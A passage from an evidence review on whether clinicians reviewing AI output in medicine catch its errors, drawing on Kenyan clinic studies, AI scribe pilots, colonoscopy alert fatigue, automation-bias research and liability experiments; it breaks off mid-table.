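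According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Wired's reporting, AMA chief executive John Whyte objected that some of the cited studies were simulations, that they lacked the blinding expected of good medical research, and that some contradict the essay's conclusion. Emanuel and his co-authors agree that most of the evidence is simulated, and blame liability, regulation and payment rules for the shortage of trials in real clinics.

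Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, adds that better scores on a task don't always mean healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an LLM improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians using AI, not AI alone, so it gives reason to doubt task scores as a measure of patient benefit but is not direct evidence against autonomous AI.

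### Who gets the facts from the patient

*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler to criticisms by Robert Wachter, a physician and author of a book on AI in medicine. Wachter accepts that AI will often do better than doctors when it gets a well-organised set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. He points to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

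Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One layperson reported "the worst headache of their life" as a bad headache, a mistake that a person with the headache would be less likely to make. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite AMIE's high ratings for taking a medical history. Their first point is fair, but AMIE's patients were actors, so neither study shows how well AI questions people who are really ill.

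Their best evidence is Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician who could view the AI's advice then saw the patient and made their own recommendations. On average, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is close to a direct test of the third premise, and the physicians failed it. But some of them may not have read the AI's advice, and so never judged it.

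Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points to other limits. The patients used a virtual urgent care service and had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. The physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, so a service that ran on this AI alone would have had no answer for those patients.

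### Whether a better AI makes reviewers worse

The third step of the essay's argument matters most for clinician review. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel explained that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. By the break-even rule, he is right unless doctors very rarely override correct answers. In 10,000 cases, such an AI makes ten errors. A doctor who corrects 40% of them fixes four, so review does more harm than good if the doctor also spoils more than four of the 9,990 correct answers, or about one in 2,500. The false override rate in the Barrett's study was hundreds of times higher than that.

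But doctors may well override less as the AI improves. A doctor who accepted everything would be exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so review would waste time but wouldn't make care less accurate. Whether review does make care less accurate depends on how doctors behave with very accurate systems they know well, which most experiments haven't tested. In a comparison that the essay cites, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it had 76%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in studies of this kind had never used an advanced generative AI system. How doctors work with the AI may matter too. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a trial that a later section covers.

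Doctors may also know things that the AI doesn't, even when it is more accurate overall. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Lam and colleagues (2025) gave five LLMs 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The models put the correct diagnosis first more often when they also received several resident physicians' pooled lists of possible diagnoses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* similarly reports that people often knew the right diagnosis when AI failed, and that groups of several people and several AI models were the most accurate.

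Both findings count against leaving doctors out altogether, but neither is about doctors reviewing an AI's answer. In Lam and colleagues' study, the doctors gave their opinions to the model, which produced the final answer. A single physician's list sometimes improved the model's performance and sometimes made it worse. A hospital that relies on one clinician to check the AI's answer can't assume it will get the benefit of pooling several independent opinions.

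### Unusual patients

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard question whether accuracy is the right test for treatment decisions. Trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, but many patients have several illnesses, difficult circumstances, or goals that differ from what the trial measured. Parsons and Rodman therefore think that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine.

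Suppose an AI follows the guideline and recommends a second blood pressure drug for a frail man who has fallen twice and cares most about not falling again. His doctor leaves the drug out because it could make him dizzy. A study that scores treatment against the guideline would count this as a false override, although the doctor may have chosen better for him. One of the essay's five tasks is prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, so some of the AI's measured advantage on that task could come from cases like this. How much is unknown, and doctors also depart from guidelines for bad reasons. An AI given the man's history of falls and his wishes might also leave the drug out.

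For diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer, the essay acknowledges a few studies since 2024 in which physicians did as well as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features.

### From lower accuracy to no reviewer

The claim that clinician review lowers average accuracy has fair support for tasks where the AI is clearly better than the clinician. Whether hospitals should stop review also depends on how serious the remaining errors are, who is responsible for them, and what patients want.

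An average can hide a few very serious errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, five of them fatal. A clinician catches four of the fatal errors, perhaps because they are conspicuous, like a tenfold overdose, and 20 of the other 95. The clinician also wrongly overrides 99 of the 9,900 correct answers. Errors rise from 100 to 175, but deaths fall from five to one if none of the false overrides is fatal. If five of them are fatal, six patients die with review, compared with five without it.

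Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about fields such as radiology, where it may be worth keeping people involved if they can prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when AI is more accurate on average. Many of the experiments in their meta-analysis measured only overall accuracy, so they can't show whether people do prevent such errors.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors are themselves dangerous, citing an estimate that they make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That is a strong reason to use AI, but the estimate isn't about doctors reviewing a good AI, so it doesn't show whether those reviewers remove more serious errors than they add. A trial could find out by comparing severe harm under AI alone with severe harm under AI plus review. In a separate essay, Vinod Khosla and a co-author ask for a willingness to experiment with putting AI in control, which is a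 more modest demand than removing reviewers now.

Somebody also has to answer for the decision. Parsons and Rodman consider this the clinician's lasting role, and say the responsibility is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result. A clinician who signs whatever the software produces would not meet that condition. Accountability does not require a clinician to check every output, since the law could make the developer or the hospital liable instead. But someone would have to arrange that before the reviewer left, or an injured patient might have nobody to hold responsible. Emanuel himself lists liability among the unsolved problems.

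The patient may also want a person to decide. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. He thinks not, but patients might answer differently if they knew that the LLM was less likely than a doctor to miss a heart attack. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This result reflects the preferences of physicians, who have an interest in keeping that authority.

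Wachter expects patients to keep valuing what doctors offer besides diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Emanuel accepts that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. Patients could reasonably differ on whether to accept a slightly higher risk of error in return for a doctor who knows them. A hospital that removed the reviewer for everyone because of average accuracy would be making that choice for them.

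## What happens to wrong advice in working clinics

The fourth premise of the argument for clinician review is that ordinary work leaves clinicians enough time and authority to check advice and reject it. Experiments can't test this well, because participants usually have a single task and no patients waiting. Researchers in working clinics can observe clinicians doing their ordinary work, but must find the wrong advice in the records afterwards and judge how bad it was.

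### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, non-doctors with a three-year diploma who can diagnose and prescribe independently. In early 2024, Penda added an "AI Consult" button to its electronic records. Pressing it sent the anonymised visit notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI LLM, which returned comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. Officers could ignore the comments, so they had the authority that Adam Hart lacked in Nevada.

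In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which an officer had used the tool. The panel looked for risks to the patient in the officer's first notes, the AI's advice and the final notes.

| What the physicians found | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
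| Harmful advice, fully adopted | 25 | 1.7% |
| Harmful advice, partly adopted | 42 | 2.9% |
| Harmful advice, not acted on | 48 | 3.3% |
| Risk in the first notes, removed after the advice | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes, reduced after the advice | 51 | 3.5% |
| Risk in the first notes, left in place | 420 | 28.6% |

The AI gave harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and the officers kept it out of the final notes in 48 of these (42%). Their true correction rate is probably no higher than 42%, because an officer who ignores bad advice may still make a wrong decision. The officers also didn't necessarily recognise the advice as harmful in those 48 visits. In 917 of all 1,469 visits (62%), they changed nothing after consulting the AI, whether its advice was good or bad. In some of the 48, the officer may have only skimmed the advice or already settled on a plan.

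Some mistakes were easy to spot, such as when the AI read "FGC", a Kenyan officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Spotting others took local knowledge. The AI flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but that level is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. In one visit, an officer overrode an unsafe recommendation and correctly diagnosed and referred the patient. In another, an officer followed harmful advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

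The advice reduced existing risks in 118 visits and introduced harmful suggestions into the notes in 67. In one visit, an officer had recorded only a child's cough and abdominal pain. After the AI pointed to chronic soiling and possible constipation, the officer examined the child again and started treatment. The officers' own uncorrected mistakes were a far more common danger than the AI's. In 362 visits, the AI gave helpful advice about a risk and the officer did not change the plan.

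Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. But with only 67 cases, there could have been none by chance even if the true injury rate were as high as about 4%.

### Why harmful advice seemed more persuasive

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Taken at face value, these figures mean patients would have been better off if the officers had tossed a coin to decide whether to follow each piece of advice.

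The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases that the panel had rated as major safety concerns, many were judgement calls, and one panel member had contributed 10 of them. In most, the AI had left something out, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer could be counted as adopting such advice without doing anything. Helpful advice counted as adopted only if the officer changed the plan, which officers usually didn't do. That difference alone would make harmful advice look more persuasive.

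This is a better result for the AI than for clinician review. If the officer makes a mistake and the AI approves it, the officer has even less reason to look again. As in the Barrett's oesophagus study, a reviewer offers little protection against an error they share.

The reviewed visits were also unusual because the safety review included only those in which officers chose the tool's "comprehensive" answer. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers at these clinics chose that answer in 15% of their uses of the tool and a one-paragraph summary in 61%. Penda had added the summary because officers found the longer answers unsuited to a busy clinic. Officers who chose the comprehensive answer may have been unusually careful or had unusual difficulty with the case.

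Officers could also give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. If officers had noticed most of the harmful advice, they would probably have given more negative ratings, although they may have rated mainly the answers they liked.

### A randomised trial in the same clinics

The safety review had no comparison group, so it can't show how patients would have fared without the AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that could show this. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against the case for autonomous AI.

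The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a new version of AI Consult from April to July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from the AI with one patient to the next. The new version analysed notes as the officer wrote them, whereas officers had to press a button to run the earlier one. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

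The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians decided which cases met this definition. Neither they nor the research assistants knew which group a patient's officer was in.

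Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a difference.

The raw rate was slightly higher with the AI but the adjusted odds were lower, possibly because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

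When officers had the AI, reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in their notes appropriate, with odds about 70% higher for each. Some of this improvement may be only in the notes, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them.

Thirty-three patients had serious adverse events, including six deaths, and an independent review attributed none to the AI. In an exploratory analysis added afterwards, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went to hospital. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harms. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and later simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

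### When officers disregarded good warnings

A red alert meant that the AI had flagged a critical problem in what the officer had written. Experts reviewed 1,000 visits with such alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

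The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 visits. At least 634 of the other 716 responses were to good advice, even if all the neutral or unsafe advice was given in those visits. Officers were therefore much more often reluctant to follow correct warnings than willing to accept wrong ones.

The safety review suggests one reason for this reluctance. When the earlier version of the tool gave poor advice, it often recommended tests or medicines that the clinics didn't have, and officers reported losing confidence in it after such answers. A useless recommendation may not harm the current patient, but it may make the officer less likely to follow good advice later.

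Lack of time may be another reason. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so officers with the AI had to see the patient and weigh the AI's comments in about the same time that the others had for the patient alone.

### How harmful advice can leave average outcomes unchanged

Physicians found harmful advice in the final notes of the first study, yet patients in the second did no worse on average with the AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) uses the two studies to argue for measuring three things separately: what the AI recommends, what clinicians do with it, and what happens to patients. Harm can be prevented at any of these stages, and when some patients are still harmed, benefits to others can hide that harm in the average.

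A rough calculation shows how. In the safety review, harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6% of visits, and existing risk fell in 8.0%. Let $q$ be the chance that a piece of adopted harmful advice causes a treatment failure, and $r$ the chance that a reduction in risk prevents one. The treatment failure rate then changes by

$$0.046q - 0.080r.$$

If both chances are 4%, harmful advice causes 1.8 failures per 1,000 patients and helpful advice prevents 3.2, for a net fall of 1.4. If $r$ is only 2%, the failure rate rises by 0.2 per 1,000. The trial estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Both results fall within that range, so the trial could not have distinguished between them. The chances are invented, and the trial tested a different version of the tool, but the calculation shows that nearly two patients per 1,000 could be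 harmed without noticeably raising the average failure rate.

The advice harms different patients from the ones it helps. A hospital may reasonably accept a tool that prevents more injuries than it causes, but this net benefit isn't evidence that its clinicians are catching the tool's errors.

Many mistakes also have no visible effect within two weeks. About 60% of the trial's patients had fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will probably feel better by day 14 and have nothing to report at the follow-up call. A missed case of diabetes might cause most of its harm years later.

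### Replies to patients' messages

Clinicians handle text far more often than they make difficult diagnoses. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites a figure of about 150 inbox messages a day for a typical primary care physician, who spends about an hour and a half on them, or an average of 36 seconds each. Some presumably need only a glance, but checking a drug dose means opening the patient's chart, which alone could take 36 seconds.

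In theory, an AI draft frees time for such checks. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which implies that replies took nearly five minutes without a draft. The figure doesn't show whether doctors saved the time by typing less, which is harmless, or by thinking less about the answer.

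Other evidence suggests that drafts save little or no time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, which means more text to check. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. They concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

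If so, a doctor with a full inbox can keep the time saving only by editing less than the draft needs.

Frequent editing is mildly reassuring because it shows that clinicians read at least part of the draft. But a doctor can soften the opening sentence and leave a wrong dose in the third paragraph. Acceptance rates are no more informative. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study with actors as patients, supervising physicians accepted the AI's messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but this doesn't show how many of the messages were wrong. The physicians said in interviews that the set-up gave them too few ways to contact the patient directly, so they couldn't easily resolve a doubt by asking.

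### Notes that software writes

The best information on errors in AI-written visit notes comes from a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In the pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. They found that 18% of those drafts left something out and 11.5% contained invented information.

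Physicians found an error that could have caused serious harm in 19 drafts (5.3%). One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not recommended. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, the same kind of error that led to the London patient's screening invitation. The true rate could be higher, because each physician assessed drafts of their own visits and could report only the errors they noticed.

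These physicians were looking for errors because that was their task in the pilot. In routine use, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 143 (14.9%) unedited.

An unedited note may have been correct, and Taylor and colleagues don't report whether any of the 143 contained a serious error. If physicians had left notes unedited regardless of quality, about 0.8% of all notes (5.3% of 14.9%), or some 60 in the pilot, would have had a serious error and no edits. This estimate is too high if physicians noticed and corrected some of those errors, but it also leaves out notes in which the physician changed something else and missed a serious error.

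When clinicians do edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change the medical content rather than the style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits and found that edits most often concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Only 7.2% concerned style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use only the sections of a draft that they consider reliable. This spares them from checking the sections where the software is weakest, but it helps only if they identify those sections correctly.

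So clinicians do catch factual errors in notes, but neither study of editing gives a correction rate, because a count of edits doesn't include the errors that clinicians left in. To measure the rate, researchers would have to compare a recording of the visit with both the draft and the signed note.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. They used AI models to propose errors and then to challenge them, and found a verified failure in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on how strict the standard was. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a treatment and then explicitly withdrew it, but two of the products recorded it as given. A busy doctor could easily miss that error because the note matches something they remember saying.

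### Volume and time

A simple model shows what a heavy workload does to the correction rate. Suppose that a clinician has $T$ minutes to review $N$ outputs and that a proper check takes $t$ minutes. If there isn't time to check everything, the share the clinician can check is $T/(Nt)$. If a proper check catches a share $c$ of the errors, and errors in unchecked outputs all get through, the correction rate is

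$$d = \frac{T}{Nt} \times c.$$

A clinician who has 90 minutes for 150 messages and spends two minutes on each check can check 30% of the messages. If each check has a 60% chance of catching an error, the clinician corrects 18% of the errors. With 200 messages in the same time, the correction rate falls to 13.5%. All of these numbers except the 90 minutes and 150 messages are invented.

An experiment that gives participants enough time for every case measures something close to $c$. The correction rate in a clinic may be much lower, even if the clinicians are just as skilled. Clinicians can partly compensate by spending their time where an error would do most harm, for example on messages about medicines rather than appointment requests, but only if they can recognize which messages are dangerous.

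AI can also reduce workload, though the evidence varies by type of tool. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. AI scribes reduced time pressure and effort, but each result came from only two studies of volunteers who had adopted the tools early. AI for reading images and supporting decisions had mixed effects and sometimes increased workload. One tool for predicting sepsis in children left staff with more work and more alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after seeing many of them.

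Less effort for the doctor isn't always better for the patient. A doctor may find an AI scribe less tiring because it does the typing, or because the doctor has stopped reading the notes closely. Gong and colleagues found no study that had used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI output or complacency about it.

### Repeated alerts in colonoscopy

Alert fatigue in colonoscopy may develop within a single working day. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital, 880 with software that marks possible growths and 820 without it. They compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma at different points in their daily schedule.

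| Place in the day's schedule | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to third examination | 49.9% | 39.4% | +10.5 points |
| Fourth to seventh examination | 39.9% | 40.9% | −1.0 points |

Doctors found many more adenomas with the software early in the day, but the benefit had disappeared by the fourth examination. General tiredness doesn't explain this well, because detection without the software stayed the same all day. The decline seems to come from something about working with the alerts.

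Huang and colleagues infer alert fatigue from this pattern but did not measure it directly, as they could have by counting how often doctors ignored a correct mark. There were also fewer late examinations than early ones. The benefit shrank by 11.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points based on the published confidence intervals, so the drop could be due to chance, though that is not very likely.

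False alarms probably contribute to such fatigue. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* tested two products in about 3,000 patients. Both detected every growth when the software ran alone, but only the one with fewer false alarms significantly improved the doctors' detection rate. This fits the Kenyan officers' reports of losing confidence after poor advice, although the false alarms may also have taken up the doctors' time or distracted them.

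Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that filtering alerts before they reach physicians can reduce the number physicians receive while shifting the work of checking to someone else. Similarly, the central monitoring team in California sends its alerts to bedside nurses.

### What written cases overstate and understate

Experiments with written or simulated cases mostly overstate how often clinicians get wrong advice in practice. The planted error rates described earlier ranged from 14% to 52%. The Kenyan physicians judged 7.8% of the AI's answers harmful, and the UC Davis physicians found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of drafts. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, since advice can be wrong without being harmful.

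The experiments look more realistic on how often clinicians resist wrong advice. The Kenyan officers did not act on 42% of the harmful advice, while surgeons in the incision experiment rejected 39% of the wrong suggestions and the mostly nursing participants in the vignette study rejected 50%. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the officers often ignored good advice too. Participants in an experiment have to respond to each recommendation, but clinicians at work can leave advice unread. This protects patients from some bad advice but also deprives them of some good advice, and most experiments miss both effects.

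Sánchez also points out that the radiologists in the mammography experiment believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. The experiment therefore measured their response to supposed AI advice, rather than to a tool they used every day and knew from months of good or bad experience.

Experiments with written cases also usually leave out things that make checking hard, such as a fourth colonoscopy of the day, a phone call in the middle of a prescription or a queue outside the door. Fatigue and interruptions will usually make review worse than the experiments suggest. But clinicians at work also have more ways to catch an error, because they can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or tell the patient to come back if the treatment doesn't help.

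Few studies of real care are available yet to compare with the experiments. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a count of 4,609 published studies of LLMs in clinical medicine. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Incident reports don't fill the gap. An analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning found that 16% described actual harm, but nobody knows how often clinicians had used the devices without incident, or how many injuries went unreported because no one connected them with the software.

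## Whether having something to lose makes clinicians check more carefully

The fifth and last premise of the argument for clinician review is that clinicians have enough reasons to check carefully even though the patient bears the harm. The Kenyan officers who adopted harmful advice did not have to take the medicines they prescribed, and a radiologist who overlooks a tumour does not fall ill as a result.

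### What a clinician can lose

A wrong decision can physically harm the patient. It can also leave the clinician with legal liability, a damaged professional reputation, and guilt, but each of these depends on further events.

A doctor faces legal consequences only if the patient is injured, suspects a mistake and makes a claim. An insurer usually covers any damages, but the doctor still has to go through the case. A doctor's professional standing suffers if colleagues, an employer or a licensing board hear about the error. Doctors can feel guilty even if nobody else knows about the error, but they can't feel guilty about an injury they never learn of.

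These consequences weigh on clinicians. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress in the profession, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of respondents. It also warns of moral injury, the distress of taking part in something one believes is wrong, among radiologists who hand decisions to an AI they know is imperfect. In a European survey it cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

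### The argument that reviewers will check too little

By the earlier rule, a check that costs $c$ and lowers the chance of an injury by $r$ is worthwhile if $rL > c$, where $L$ is the harm that the injury does. But a clinician who bears only a share $s$ of the harm, and who thinks only of their own interests, will make the check only if

$$rsL > c.$$

For example, suppose a check costs the clinician £5 and lowers the chance of a £100,000 injury by 1 in 1,000. It prevents £100 of harm on average, but a clinician who bears 2% of the harm gains only £2 from it, so they will skip it. They would have to bear more than 5% to gain more than the check costs them. These numbers are invented, but whenever clinicians bear less than 100% of the harm, some checks would benefit the patient but not the clinician.

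The weak point of this argument is that it assumes doctors are self-interested. A doctor who cares about patients acts as if $s$ were larger, and a doctor who cares about them as much as about themselves would make every worthwhile check. Still, the argument makes the testable predictions that people who would suffer the harm themselves will check carefully and that giving reviewers more to lose will make them check more.

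### Pilots and drivers

Pilots and drivers risk their own lives along with their passengers', and some of them still rely too much on automation. In February 1985, one of the four engines of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The captain left the autopilot on while the crew dealt with the engine. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, and the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain had failed to monitor the flight instruments properly and that over-reliance on the autopilot had contributed to the accident.

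The board reached a similar conclusion about a driver who died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. His Tesla steered into a highway barrier while using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. Investigators found that he had relied too much on the system and had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. He had told his family that the car had veered towards that barrier before. Neither the risk to his own life nor what he knew of the fault made him watch the road.

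The formula is consistent with this, because a person's behaviour depends on how much they believe a check will achieve. If a pilot values their life at £10 million and believes that one more look at the instruments lowers the chance of death by 1 in 100 million, the look is worth 10 pence to them. A larger stake makes little difference to someone who believes there is almost no chance of failure, and a system that has worked reliably for a long time encourages that belief.

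These accidents show that a personal stake doesn't guarantee careful checking, though it may still help. Accident investigators don't see the many flights on which a worried pilot noticed a fault in time, and nobody knows how the captain would have behaved if he had been flying from the ground.

### Having to answer for accuracy

Experiments can't ethically put anyone's life at risk, but they can vary what people have to answer for. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes how people behave when little is at stake. Her team gave 80 students a simulated flying task as part of their course requirements. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only the gauges and a map.

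Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. So too much faith in the aid can't be the whole explanation, and many students may not have checked.

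Accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone, can make people check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people in a similar simulation showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the second prediction. It doesn't support holding clinicians accountable for speed, which hospitals can measure much more easily than accuracy.

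Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also focused on whether participants felt accountable.

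The result about pilots' feelings comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, and being careful may make pilots feel accountable rather than the other way round. If the feeling does matter, the students and pilots probably differed because the pilots already felt responsible for flying safely, so the experimenters' instructions added little. Doctors and nurses are probably more like the pilots, but there is little evidence to go on. Wilkins, in a university thesis, notes that most research on accountability has looked at how people deal with other people, not machines.

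### Effort and pay

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned earlier, also tested whether money helps people catch errors. Online workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to decide whether the figure was right. Half also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and half could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

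The bonus made no meaningful difference, but it was small. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, about 4% of the £1.95 that everyone received for the task. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best and that the task was hard for them.

The kinds of error participants caught support this explanation. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count. They could find a wrong digit by looking carefully, but they had to understand a rule to notice that a figure broke it. Similarly, a bonus or the threat of a lawsuit might persuade a doctor to compare a drug dose with the chart, but it would not help the doctor recognise a rare disease they had never seen.

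The extra work of entering the right figure made people miss more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer of its correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower.

The AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted towards the results, so the lost corrections slightly outweighed the avoided false overrides. With a tool that is seldom wrong, the same change in behaviour would reduce total errors, although more of the AI's own errors would get through.

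Nothing the participants reviewed could injure anyone. Clinicians may respond more strongly to consequences than online workers do to a few pence, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether liability or conscience makes clinicians check more carefully.

### Denials signed in bulk

Some doctors review decisions about patients they never meet. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a US health insurer, used software to pick out claims for tests that the insurer did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica.

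Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the software is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment of routine claims and does not use AI, and that the review takes place after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. The last point matters for the comparison with clinical AI, because a patient whose claim Cigna refused might face an unexpected bill but had already had the test.

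These doctors had much less to lose than a doctor who treats patients. They would probably never hear from the person who got the bill, and their employer saved money when they agreed with the software. They checked almost nothing, as the argument from self-interest predicts. But Cigna also let its doctors sign many denials at once, and they might have read the files if the company had required it. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the lack of checking came from the doctors having little to lose and how much came from their employer not wanting much checking.

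### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

Lawmakers can change when doctors are liable, but they can't make doctors feel guilty. Whether more liability would protect patients depends on what it encourages doctors to do.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other a lung cancer. The versions of each story differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*,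 give these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
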